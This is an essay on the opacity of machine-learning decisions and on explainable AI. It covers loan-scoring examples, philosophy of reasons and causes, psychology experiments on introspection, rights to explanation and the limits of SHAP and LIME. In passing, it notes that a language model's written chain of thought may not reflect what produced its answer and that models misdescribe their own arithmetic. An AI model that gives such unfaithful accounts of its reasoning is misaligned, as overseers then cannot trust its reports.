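# Machine reasoning that people cannot follow or check, and the limits of explaining it

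## What makes a machine's reasoning opaque

In writing about artificial intelligence, a computer system is opaque if a person can see what went in and what came out, but not how or why the input led to the output. Such a system is usually called a black box. Philosophers first studied the problem in scientific computer simulations. It became a public concern when banks, hospitals and government offices began to rely on programs whose rules no person had written. A research field called explainable AI, or XAI, tries to explain how and why these systems produce their results.

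Most later definitions of opacity start from one that the philosopher Paul Humphreys gave in 2009. He called a process opaque to a person at a given time if, at that time, the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowing its result. On this definition, as Zednik points out in *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019), a system is opaque only in relation to a particular person. The engineer who built a bank's loan program, the clerk who runs it and the applicant it turns down may know very different amounts about how it works.

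### A rule that nobody wrote

In an ordinary program, a person writes the rule. If a bank wants to refuse everyone who earns under £20,000, a programmer types that condition, and anyone who can read code can find it. A learned model gets its rule from examples. The developers might collect records of several thousand past borrowers, with each person's income, age and home address, called features, and whether they repaid the loan. The developers also choose the general form of a calculation but leave some of its numbers, called weights, unset. The weights determine how strongly one quantity affects another. Training is the search for weights that bring the calculation's output close to the known outcomes. To make a prediction after training, someone enters a new applicant's features and reads off a risk score.

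A toy case with one feature and one weight shows the mechanism. Let the risk score be the weight multiplied by the share of income that goes on debt. One past borrower had a share of 0.5 and defaulted, so the right score was 1. The weight starts at an arbitrary 0.6, which gives a score of 0.3. Squaring the gap of 0.7 gives an error of 0.49. The slope of that error with respect to the weight is −0.7, which means that a slightly larger weight would make the error smaller. The training program therefore moves the weight a small step against the slope. With a step size of 0.1 the weight becomes 0.67, the score 0.335 and the error about 0.44. Then comes the next borrower. In general:

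new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

This procedure, gradient descent, underlies most training today. In a neural network, the kind of model behind most current systems, it adjusts the weights used in layers of small calculations, called units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by its weights, adds them up, applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum and passes the result on. A network can have millions of weights, and a large language model can have billions.

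Developers choose the architecture, the training method and the examples, but not the values of the weights, so, as Zednik puts it, they do not wholly determine how the system solves its problem. This also makes the method attractive, because training can find solutions that no programmer would have thought of. The middle layers of a network compute new features from the ones people supplied. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), these new features may have no clear meaning for scientists who know the field.

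### Secrecy, skill and scale

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, traced opacity to three sources: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, observers' lack of technical skill, and a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and the scale and style of human reasoning. Each source needs its own remedy, which may not address the others.

Some machine reasoning is opaque because someone chooses not to disclose it, and the remedy is disclosure. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity and AI*, uses the term "shallow opacity" for cases such as a bank telling a customer only that the system has decided, although the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, list possible reasons for secrecy: trade secrets, the privacy of other people in the data, and the worry that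 applicants will game a rule they know. A confidential audit avoids much of the problem, but the customer has to trust the auditor.

When the obstacle is a lack of technical skill, disclosure alone achieves little, because an applicant who cannot read code gains nothing from receiving it. Technical education helps, but more slowly than an expert working on the applicant's behalf.

Neither remedy is enough to overcome the mismatch of scale. An engineer with full access and every relevant qualification can print out all the weights and still not know why the network scored one applicant at 0.8 and another at 0.3, because the effect of any one weight depends on many others and on the case at hand. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) describes people who are competent to understand a machine in principle but cannot in practice, because it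 has too many connections to go through. The remaining options are to build a simpler model in the first place, to keep learned models out of decisions where institutions owe people reasons, or to construct a separate account of the result afterwards, which researchers call a post-hoc explanation. Simplicity has its own limits, since a fully disclosed rule can still be inscrutable, with too many interlocking parts to grasp, or nonintuitive, based on a relationship that nobody can sensibly explain.

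The three sources often occur together. A credit-scoring model may be a trade secret, unreadable to the people it scores, and too large for its makers to follow. If an agency responds to complaints by publishing the code, it removes only the secrecy.

Müller thinks the mismatch is permanent in some "deeply" opaque systems, where even experts who make every effort cannot remove the opacity. Humphreys similarly called a process essentially opaque to a person who cannot possibly know its relevant elements. Zednik takes "cannot" here to refer to practical limits of time, money and computing power. If so, better tools would make fewer processes essentially opaque. Whether the opacity can be removed also depends largely on which part of the machine's history one wants to understand.

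### Opaque predictions and opaque learning

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity that the phrase "black box" conflates. Prediction opacity means not knowing which real-world patterns the trained model's rule encodes. Learning opacity means not understanding how the weights changed during training, and why training runs fast, stalls or ends where it does.

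A model's predictions can be impossible for people to follow even when they understand how it learned. Imagine a model that scores loan applicants by adding up, for each of a million recorded details, a number based on how often that detail occurred among past defaulters. A person could recompute any one of these numbers from the records with a pencil, but could not keep a million of them in mind to follow a prediction.

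The learning in neural networks is opaque too, and Stein and Raidl explain this by treating training as a complex dynamical system, like the weather or populations of predators and prey. Many such systems are sensitive to their starting point. For example, applying the rule "multiply x by 1 − x, then by 4" ten times turns 0.51 into about 0.530, but 0.52 into about 0.996. The counterpart in network training is the recipe developers use to draw the initial weights at random. Stein and Raidl cite experiments in which recipes that differed only in the parameters of one probability distribution led to differences of up to 12 per cent in test error. In another experiment they cite, a network settled on a solution under one recipe but never did under the other.

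Feedback during training also contributes to opacity. Each change to a weight depends on the slope of the error, which depends on the current values of all the weights, so every change alters the slope for the next one. Researchers have found no tractable formula for predicting how the weights of realistic networks will change, so they run the training and observe what happens. Although the program is exactly specified, studying it is therefore an experimental science, with the usual hazards of statistical inference.

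Training is also sensitive to the examples and their order. In an experiment by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang, a change to one training image, too small to see, reversed the model's predictions on 16 of 30 test images.

Stein and Raidl conclude that learning opacity does not come from restricted access, since researchers here have a complete and exact description of the process and still cannot foresee even its broad course. They add that some of the opacity may be irreducible, because a learning process without these properties would be a different kind of learning process. Their point about access seems right, but their point about irreducibility is weaker. Koh and Liang designed their image to do damage, so it is evidence of what can happen rather than what usually happens, and Stein and Raidl know of no study of whether explanations of training carry over from one dataset to another.

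A refused applicant mostly wants to know what the finished model did with her case, so learning opacity matters less to her than to developers, who need to know what the next round of training will produce. The two concerns overlap when somebody asks why the model gives so much weight to home addresses, because answering that requires knowing how it was trained.

### Opaque to whom, and for what purpose

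Four groups of people deal with such a system. Developers build it, users work with its output, subjects are the people whose cases it decides, and auditors (here including regulators and judges) examine it from outside. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023) identifies roughly the same four groups from a review of legal requirements.

Zednik uses a loan program to show what different people need to know. The engineer must know which internal quantities carry the influence from input to output in order to repair the program. The loan officer must know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. An auditor wants to find out whether a foreign place of birth raises the score, and the applicant wants to know which facts about him counted. A printout of the weights helps only the engineer, and only in part. Zednik observes that for several of these people, transparency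 means knowing which facts about the world the system's numbers stand for, and has little to do with looking inside the system.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) summarises the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how programmers have put it into code, and knowing how the program actually ran, on which hardware and with which data. An auditor can know the first two and still not know what happened in a particular run.

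People may also want an explanation for different reasons: to follow a result, check whether it is right, contest it, or obtain a different one. Wachter and colleagues set out three aims for the people subject to a decision, which are to understand it, to have grounds for challenging it, and to know what to change to get the result they want next time. An explanation can easily meet one of these aims and not another. A loan applicant who learns that the bank has recorded her income as £30,000, when she earns £36,000, can contest the refusal without understanding anything about the rule. A man of sixty who learns that he would have got the loan at forty understands the decision but can do nothing to change it, though he may now have a legal complaint.

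A person who wants to contest a result usually also needs to know more than its cause. Müller argues that when the bank's customer asks "why?", they are asking for a justification, that is, reasons that would make the refusal acceptable. Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, give "the algorithm outputted a 'no'" as an example of a true reason that explains nothing, much like a parent's "because I said so".

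Explanation methods have so far served developers best. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes that researchers often designed these methods to help themselves and other model builders inspect models, and that it is unclear whether the methods suit anyone else. *Explainable AI, but explainable to whom?* (2021), a study of needs that arise during a system's development, found that the more closely people worked with the model, the more accurate an explanation they needed. This need was easier to meet for developers than for subject-matter experts and decision-makers, who had to validate the system and rely on it, often without a basic knowledge of AI, and so needed an explanation that was both accurate and easy to understand.

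### Forms of explanation

Four forms of explanation come up again and again in research and in law.

A feature attribution assigns each input feature a share of the result. For example, it might estimate how much of a high risk score came from income and how much from the address. For a photograph, the attribution is usually a heatmap that marks the pixels with the largest shares. Methods differ in how they calculate the shares, and the best known uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory.

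A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan refused on an income of £30,000 that the bank would have granted on £45,000. Anyone able to run the model can check such a statement by entering the changed figure, without examining how the model works inside. But many counterfactuals can be true of the same refusal, so someone has to choose which ones to tell the applicant.

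A chain of thought is the series of steps that a language model, a network trained to continue text, writes out before it answers. It reads like a person's reasoning, but it is also output of the model, and a reader can follow every step without learning whether those steps produced the answer.

Researchers describe the model's internals by directly studying its weights and the intermediate values it computes. They try to find out what particular parts of the network respond to, such as a certain kind of object in a picture, and how those parts combine to produce a result.

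All four raise the question of whether an explanation is faithful or merely plausible. A plausible explanation makes sense to the person who receives it, while a faithful one describes what actually produced the result. Zednik retells an old and probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy ones in photographs. It did well because the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. It would be plausible but false to say that the network recognized the shape of the turret. The faithful explanation, that it relied on the sky, sounds absurd, but a commander would need to know it before giving the order to fire.

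Faithfulness alone is not enough either. A complete record of every multiplication in the network would be faithful but useless. Besold and Uckelman therefore allow a practical explanation to fall short of the truth, as long as it is approximately true, is relevant to the purpose of the question and lets the hearer act in a more informed way. This is reasonable for a customer who wants the gist of a decision, but riskier for one who wants to contest it. If place of birth contributed two per cent to a refusal, an explanation that omits it is still approximately true, but the customer would not learn the one fact that might have won her case.

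### What each kind of evidence can test

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the model works, so asking people cannot settle whether it is. Researchers can test this directly by changing an input or an internal quantity and checking whether the result changes as the explanation implies. Their findings hold for the models and cases tested. A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of models by showing that no method of a certain kind will meet certain requirements on any of them, but it does not establish whether a system in use satisfies the proof's assumptions.

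Finding out whether an explanation helps requires studying people. Experiments can measure whether people who receive an explanation predict the model's behaviour better, catch more of its mistakes or make better decisions. Surveys record what people want and what they consider fair, but respondents may be satisfied with a false explanation. Court and regulatory files show what institutions hand over when a person insists on an explanation, which experiments and surveys cannot show, but they cover only people who knew enough to complain and persisted. Conceptual argument can show that two demands on an explanation conflict, or that an experiment meant to measure faithfulness measured plausibility instead, though it cannot establish how often anything happens.

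## Acting inside a process and observing it from outside

An explanation that satisfies an auditor can be useless to the applicant, partly because the applicant knows less, but also because she is a participant in the decision and the auditor is an observer. A participant has to decide what to do, so she thinks about her options and the reasons for and against them. An observer wants to describe or predict what happens, so he looks for causes and regularities. For example, a borrower wondering whether to pay this month's instalment is a participant, while an analyst who estimates that people like her miss one instalment in twelve is an observer. His estimate may be correct, but it does not help her decide, because whether she pays is up to her.

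A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that counts for or against an action, while a cause is whatever brings an event about. Something can be both. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963) that a person acts for a reason only if having that reason also caused the action. But many causes are not reasons. Hunger may make a loan officer harsher before lunch, but he would not use it to justify refusing a loan. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Mary, who stays at home on a Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. Her friends want to know her reasons for staying in, which a complete record of her brain states would not give them.

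### Rules and people, seen from two sides

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied this distinction to rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined an observer who watches a busy street and reports that when the light turns red, the traffic will probably stop. The observer treats the light as a sign, much as clouds are a sign of rain, and he may predict the traffic very well. But counting more cars would not show him that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop and a reason to criticise anyone who drives through it.

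The drivers accept the rule as a standard, an attitude Hart called the internal point of view. People who accept a rule intend to follow it and criticise others who break it, using words like "ought" and "wrong". They need not think the rule morally good; a judge, for example, may apply the law simply to collect her salary. Shapiro's *What Is the Internal Point of View?* corrects the common misreading that the phrase simply means an insider's view. A driver who stops only to avoid a fine is an insider, but he does not accept the rule as a standard.

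Shapiro also distinguishes two kinds of observer. One takes what Hart called the "extreme" external point of view and records only behaviour and penalties. The other reports how the participants regard the rule, as Hart did in his own theory. The data used to train a credit model resemble the extreme observer's notes, since they usually leave out why borrowers fell behind on payments.

P. F. Strawson drew a similar distinction between two attitudes to people in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). We take the participant attitude when we treat someone as a person we can argue with, thank, resent or forgive, and the objective attitude when we treat her as someone to manage, cure, train or predict. Strawson accepted that we can all take the objective attitude for a while, for reasons of policy or to escape the strain of involvement, but he doubted that anyone could live with it alone. An insurer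 who sets premiums for a million drivers can hardly avoid it. But a driver has a grievance if nobody at the company is ever willing to take the participant attitude and listen to her account of what she did.

Neither Hart's distinction nor Strawson's separates people from machines. A clerk who looks up applicants in a printed table of default rates takes the objective attitude, and could have done so a century ago.

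### How well people know their own reasons

A person can take part in a process without understanding it. John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) gives the best-known example. Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with an English rule book for matching Chinese characters to one another by shape. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's. He has carried out every step and could recite the rules, yet he has no idea what the questions were about. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. His critics replied that the man is only one part of the system and that the whole system might understand. On either view, the man himself does not understand Chinese. A caseworker who enters codes into a benefits program by following the manual may be in much the same position.

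People also misreport their own thinking. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) collected experiments in which researchers changed some factor, measured its effect on people's behaviour, and then asked them to explain that behaviour. In one experiment, 52 shoppers examined four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when interviewers suggested it. In another experiment, students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon" and later named a detergent. Across all the word pairs tested, memorising them raised the share of intended answers, such as "Tide", from about 10 to about 20 per cent. The students explained that Tide was the best-known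 brand, or that their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their choices using general beliefs about what usually influences such choices. If so, an outsider with the same beliefs should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking students to judge a job applicant and say what had influenced them. Their accounts closely matched the guesses of other students who had only heard the factors described. On this view, a person explaining her own choice often relies on the same beliefs an outside observer would use.

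Critics have found weaknesses in these experiments. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out in 1978 that each participant saw only one version of the experiment, and so could hardly know about an effect that appears only when researchers compare groups. In the detergent experiment, for example, if the word pairs raised the share of target answers from 10 to 20 per cent, about half the students who gave such an answer would have given it anyway, and some of those who credited their mothers may have been right. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts much more accurately while working on a task than when asked later why they did it. Ben Newell and David Shanks reinterpreted the stocking experiment in 2014. If shoppers went along the row comparing each pair with the one before, the order of comparison influenced their choice, and they were right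 to deny that position as such had mattered.

In an experiment published in 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues avoided the problem of comparing groups. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. In three of the fifteen trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph that the participant had rejected. Participants caught no more than 26 per cent of the swaps, even counting people who said only afterwards that they had suspected something. In the rest they explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by citing features that only the rejected face had. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wore none. The researchers found hardly any difference in detail, emotion or confidence between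 these explanations and those from ordinary trials.

That similarity suggests, but does not prove, that people construct their ordinary explanations in the same way. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, objects that the participants never gave reasons for their original choice. They failed to notice a swap, which is different from being wrong about why they chose the first face. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an interviewer who helped some participants go back over the moment of choosing in detail. Those participants caught 80 per cent of the swaps. So with help, people can often recover more of a decision than they normally report.

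The experiments support only the conclusion that a sincere and fluent explanation is weak evidence of what caused a choice. Language models that misdescribe their own arithmetic raise the same difficulty. Choosing between two strangers' faces is quick and has no consequences, so the experiments do not establish how often a loan officer who works through a file with written criteria is wrong about her reasons.

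### What a refused applicant can do with a pattern

Suppose a bank correctly tells a loan applicant that it refused her because people who have moved house three times in five years default more often. She moved for a job, then to nurse her mother, then back again. The bank's explanation leaves out these reasons because it describes her only as a member of a group.

It also leaves out what she would need to respond. She does not learn why the bank thinks it acceptable to hold a group's record against her, which is the claim she would have to dispute. She also does not learn whether moving house causes people to miss payments or only tends to accompany something that does, such as losing a job. If moving is not the cause, staying put would improve her score without making her more likely to repay. If many applicants did the same, the pattern would weaken, because the bank found it among people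 who did not know that anyone was counting their addresses. With a nonintuitive rule, she might not even be able to guess the answers to these questions.

The statement also leaves out her intentions. If the bank asks whether she will repay, she can say "I will" and mean it as a commitment rather than a forecast based on her record. The bank is entitled to want more than her word, but an account made up entirely of regularities describes her future conduct as something that will happen to her.

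Some explanations do give a person more to work with. Zerilli and colleagues reproduce four that Reuben Binns and others wrote for a driver who had failed to qualify for the cheapest car insurance:

- A list of influences marks each factor with pluses or minuses. Taking many trips at night, for example, raises the predicted chance of an accident by two pluses.
- Group figures state, among other things, that 31 per cent of drivers aged 30 to 39 qualified for the cheapest tier.
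- A similar case describes Claire, aged 38, who took a quarter of her trips at night and had an accident the following year.
- A counterfactual states that the driver would have qualified if 10 per cent or less of her driving had taken place at night.

The group figures and the story of Claire take an observer's view and only compare the driver with other drivers. The list of influences is more useful to her, because she can check whether the insurer has her night trips right. Only the counterfactual identifies a change that would have altered the result, and a nurse on night shifts cannot make that change. Even a driver who can make it has no guarantee that it will help, because the counterfactual describes how the present model would have treated different figures. If the insurer trains a new model in the spring, a driver who gave up her evening job to qualify may get nothing for it. To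 plan around the figure of 10 per cent, she needs the insurer to adopt it as a rule in Hart's sense, which is a standard that the insurer follows and accepts criticism for breaking.

### Whether machines should meet a higher standard than people

If people often do not know why they decided as they did, it may seem unfair to demand more of a machine. In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill attributes to Zerilli and colleagues the argument that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and that it is therefore a mistake to complain that they should be more transparent.

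Zerilli and colleagues support the comparison partly with evidence about officials. They cite a review that found that prejudicial publicity affects judges and jurors similarly, despite their efforts to be impartial. A judge who has settled on an outcome may search the precedents until one supports it. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's discretionary decisions or her view of whether a witness was telling the truth. When a judge states how much weight she gave each factor when sentencing, nobody can trace how her brain arrived at those weights. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords said it was unacceptable to deploy an AI system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply that no human official meets that standard if it requires revealing the inner workings of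 a decision.

Some writers want explanations of machine decisions to be like those people give one another. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who described three ways of explaining how something behaves. The physical stance uses the laws of physics. The design stance uses knowledge of how the parts work together, as a mechanic does with a chainsaw. The intentional stance treats the thing as if it were a rational agent, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. A person playing against a chess computer does best to assume that it "wants" to win and "knows" the rules, whatever is going on in its circuits. Zerilli's *Explaining machine learning decisions* turns this stance into a test for explanations. An explanation in roughly the form of beliefs and desires is often good enough for assessing whether an automated decision is justified, provided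 it also tracks how the system behaves. Zerilli classes human beings with the most complex neural networks, as systems whose inner workings nobody can follow.

On this view, the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who decides. Parole decisions call for close monitoring of results whether a board or a program makes them, while film recommendations need much less. As the one exception, Zerilli and colleagues allow that regulators could reasonably hold machines to a higher standard than people if machines became far more accurate and less discriminatory.

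Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues, whose work Young (2022) summarised for the British Psychological Society, think the public is easier on judges, recruiters and doctors than on machines because it wrongly believes it understands how these professionals decide. This illusion may underlie part of the dispute and would explain the double standard, but it does not settle whether that standard is justified. People could be mistaken about human minds and still have good reasons to ask more of machines.

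Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, offer two such grounds. One comes from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, which killed 189 people. In terms of beliefs, the plane's stability software wrongly "believed" that the nose was pointing too high, so it "decided" to push the nose down. This description is accurate but almost useless, because it omits that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which had failed. Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that facts about design can matter for people too. For example, we explain why a man with a certain neurological disorder shouts obscenities by citing the disorder, not a desire to insult. But investigators can usually examine a program's design, and engineers can change it, whereas nobody can do the same with a brain. A program's designers are therefore more responsible for what it does than anyone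 is for another adult's decisions.

The argument from responsibility seems right, though the Boeing example fits it less well than it first appears to. Engineers wrote the software by hand, so it was not a learned model, and accident investigators, not passengers, needed the details of its design. The example shows that somebody must be able to examine the design, but not that a refused applicant would be better off having those details.

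Their other argument concerns systems that cannot be described in terms of beliefs. A network that recognises dogs may depend on a feature such as x₁⁷ × x₄ × ∛x₅ ÷ x₂³, where each x is the value of one pixel. No belief that anyone could put into words corresponds to this quantity. A simpler model might approximate it in words, but Günther and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody could verify that the approximation was faithful. This is too strong, because researchers can test an approximation by changing the pixels. Still, whoever offers the explanation now has to run that test, and Zerilli's own requirement that an explanation track the system's behaviour implies the same.

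Peters challenges the human side of the comparison. He argues that when people give a reason, they commit themselves to it as well as report on their own minds. A recruiter who says she rejected someone for lack of experience invites criticism if she hires an equally inexperienced candidate the next day, so she tends to make her later decisions match what she said. Even if her stated reason was false of the first decision, it may become true of later ones. Peters cites follow-ups to the face experiment in which participants kept choosing the face they had been tricked into defending. In another study, false feedback about people's own political opinions still affected their views a week later, especially if they had argued for the false version.

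A separate program that explains a model's results has no such influence on the model. Peters imagines a model that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, and an explanation program that wrongly cites age because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. The error will persist until a programmer notices it. He also worries that explanations that sound like a person's reasons lead people to assume a commitment that nobody has made.

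This difference is real, but it helps the person judged less than Peters suggests. It helps later candidates, not the one whom the recruiter has already rejected for a reason other than the one given. It also works only if someone notices inconsistency, and a rejected candidate usually sees only the decision about her. Peters takes the rarity of complaints about inconsistency as a sign that people mostly live up to their reasons, but complaints may be rare only because few people see enough decisions to complain. The follow-up studies also show people holding steadily to opinions that experimenters had planted. And a lender could supply the missing commitment by binding itself to the reasons its software produces and overruling the model whenever its decisions don't match those reasons.

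The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure, whose objection Peters discusses, puts less trust in individuals and more in institutions. Courts and agencies surround human decision-makers with norms, colleagues and reviews that can make up for their poor self-knowledge. Zerilli and colleagues grant that committee members have to justify themselves to one another. Hill answers that machines worry us because they are opaque in a different way from people, not because people are transparent. Both replies leave open what an institution owes the people it judges, whether a person or a machine makes its decisions.

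### Why anyone is owed an explanation, and who

People depend on employers, banks and welfare offices that they often cannot avoid and whose rules they did not write. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) argues that to protect their interests there, people need what she calls informed self-advocacy. This means being able to plan around the rules before a decision and, afterwards, to spot a mistake or unfair treatment and hold someone to account. A person can do neither without knowing what the rules are, how they led to her result, and what is supposed to justify them. The argument turns the participant's point of view into a moral claim, which is separate from any legal right to an explanation. On this account, the applicant who moved house three times has a complaint even if the bank's prediction about her was correct, because the bank left her unable to act on her own behalf.

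Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, regards Vredenburgh's argument as complementary to his own, but holds that institutions owe explanations primarily to the political community. He starts from the power some people have to govern others through computer systems, for example by allocating welfare or policing what may appear online. To justify this power, those in charge must get good results, follow proper procedures and have the right to be in charge. Citizens must also be able to find out whether the last two conditions hold, which Lazar calls the publicity requirement. He imagines a town that picks 100 litter constables by a secret computer draw and keeps no record. When one of them orders a passer-by to pick up some rubbish, the passer-by cannot tell the constable from an impostor, so in Lazar's view the town has failed to give the constable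 any authority.

Lazar therefore thinks an explanation should state which rules an agency applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated like cases alike, whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result, and who authorised the system. It would include little about weights. His example is Robodebt, an automated scheme in Australia that sent thousands of people demands to repay benefits. A class action revealed that the program averaged people's incomes, a rule the government had no right to apply. The explanation has to be clear enough for a reasonably competent citizen to judge whether the agency is acting properly. An agency need not explain every decision, but it must be able to if someone asks.

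This gives Lazar an answer to Zerilli and colleagues. A welfare officer can state which rule she followed, what evidence she had and who appointed her, without special insight into her own mind. An agency that uses a learned model can be expected to answer the same questions. The psychological experiments cast little doubt on this kind of explanation, because other people can check it against the file. But if an officer disbelieved a claimant because of his accent, the file may record only that his evidence was weak, and a procedural explanation would not reveal the prejudice unless someone compared many such files.

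Lazar also considers the objection that accuracy matters more than explanation. Most patients would prefer a drug that works better for unknown reasons to a less effective one that doctors understand. He replies that medicine has three features that governing often lacks: researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and patients and doctors want the same outcome. When a judge detains a defendant because a program predicts that he would be arrested again, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released.

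Vredenburgh's and Lazar's arguments can favour different people. Lazar thinks that if an agency reaches the right result through a rule nobody authorised, the public clearly has a complaint, but the person affected by the decision may have none of her own. An agency might also satisfy the public by explaining its system as a whole, yet leave a claimant unable to tell which of her records counted against her. And Lazar's demands are strictest where an institution governs people and the stakes are high, which may not describe one private lender among many. An applicant rejected by such a lender has to rely mainly on Vredenburgh's argument to claim an explanation.

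## What proofs and tests show about explanation methods

A lender that accepts a duty to explain its refusals, but whose model is too large to read, will probably use a post-hoc method, most often feature attribution. Such methods always return an answer, but people often draw conclusions that the answer does not support.

### One refusal with four true explanations

Suppose a model refuses a loan (output 1) if the applicant has both a short address history (A) and a recent missed payment (B), and otherwise grants it (output 0). One applicant has both, and she wants to know how much each contributed to the refusal.

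The usual way to divide the result is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. The features join one at a time, in every possible order. Each gets credit for the change in output when it joins, and its share is the average of those credits. For feature i out of n features:

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

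The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values of a comparison person, called the baseline. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i.

The result depends on the baseline. Here are the outputs for a baseline person with neither A nor B, and for one with A only:

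| Features set to the applicant's values | Output, baseline with neither | Output, baseline with A only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 |

If the baseline is a person with neither A nor B, adding A changes the output only when B has already been added, which happens in half of the orders. A's share is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0.5, and B's share is also 0.5. If the baseline is a person with only A, adding A never changes the output because that person also has a short address history, so A's share is 0 and B's is 1.

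Two counterfactual explanations also hold. The bank would have granted the loan if either the short address history or the missed payment had been absent.

All four statements are true of one decision by one very simple model. But an applicant who received only the attribution of 0 and 1 might well conclude that her address history made no difference, when a longer one would have got her the loan. The attribution explains only why the bank refused her and not someone else with an equally short address history, so the numbers are an incomplete explanation unless she is also told that baseline.

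### How LIME and SHAP work

The two best-known attribution methods are LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, and SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. Both fit a simple model to the complicated one. In the notation of Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, they look for the weighted sum g that minimises

Σ over x′ of [ f(x′) − g(x′) ]² × π(x′) + Ω(g)

where f is the model, the x′ are artificial cases similar to the applicant's, π sets how much each artificial case counts, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. LIME creates the artificial cases by adding random noise to the applicant's features, counts the closest ones most, and penalises g for each feature it uses. The weights in g are the explanation.

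SHAP creates its artificial cases by mixing the applicant's values with baseline values, and chooses π so that the best-fitting sum yields the Shapley values. These are the only shares with three properties: they add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when its contribution rises. This gives SHAP a stronger mathematical foundation than LIME. However, the properties determine the shares only after someone chooses the baseline, which in SHAP is usually a sample of the training data. If half of that sample had neither A nor B and half had A only, the applicant's shares would be 0.25 and 0.75. A bank could change these shares by changing the sample, without changing its model.

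A third method, integrated gradients, works on neural networks. It adds up the slopes of the network's output along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual input.

### Whether a share reveals what the model would do

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a positive share does not, in general, mean that raising the feature would raise the score, and that a share near zero does not, in general, mean that the feature makes no difference. Both inferences are natural, and the paper cites a study of cancer trials in which Ruishan Liu and colleagues took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on survival.

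Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, which includes SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if the shares it assigns to the features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over the baseline: Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's share depends only on that feature's function.

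An example with a single feature, years at the current address, shows how completeness causes the problem. The applicant has two years and the baseline person has ten. Two models both give the applicant a risk score of 0.7 and the baseline person 0.3, so any complete method must attribute the difference of 0.4 to that feature in both cases. In one model the score falls steadily with each extra year, while in the other it rises until the fourth year and then falls. An applicant deciding whether to wait a year before reapplying needs to know which model the bank uses, and she cannot tell from the attribution.

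The theorem generalises this. Take any rule that looks at the attribution and guesses which of two behaviours the model has near the applicant's value, such as rising or falling. Let Spec be the probability that the rule is right when the model has the first behaviour, and Sens the probability that it is right when the model has the second, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Then

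Spec ≤ 1 − Sens

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both and already reaches this limit, so no rule based on these attributions is guaranteed to do better than guessing.

The proof assumes, first, that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that at least some of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood. Second, it assumes that the models the developers might have trained include ones that behave in either way near the applicant and follow straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and for them the attributions are right. The theorem also does not directly cover yes-or-no features such as A and B.

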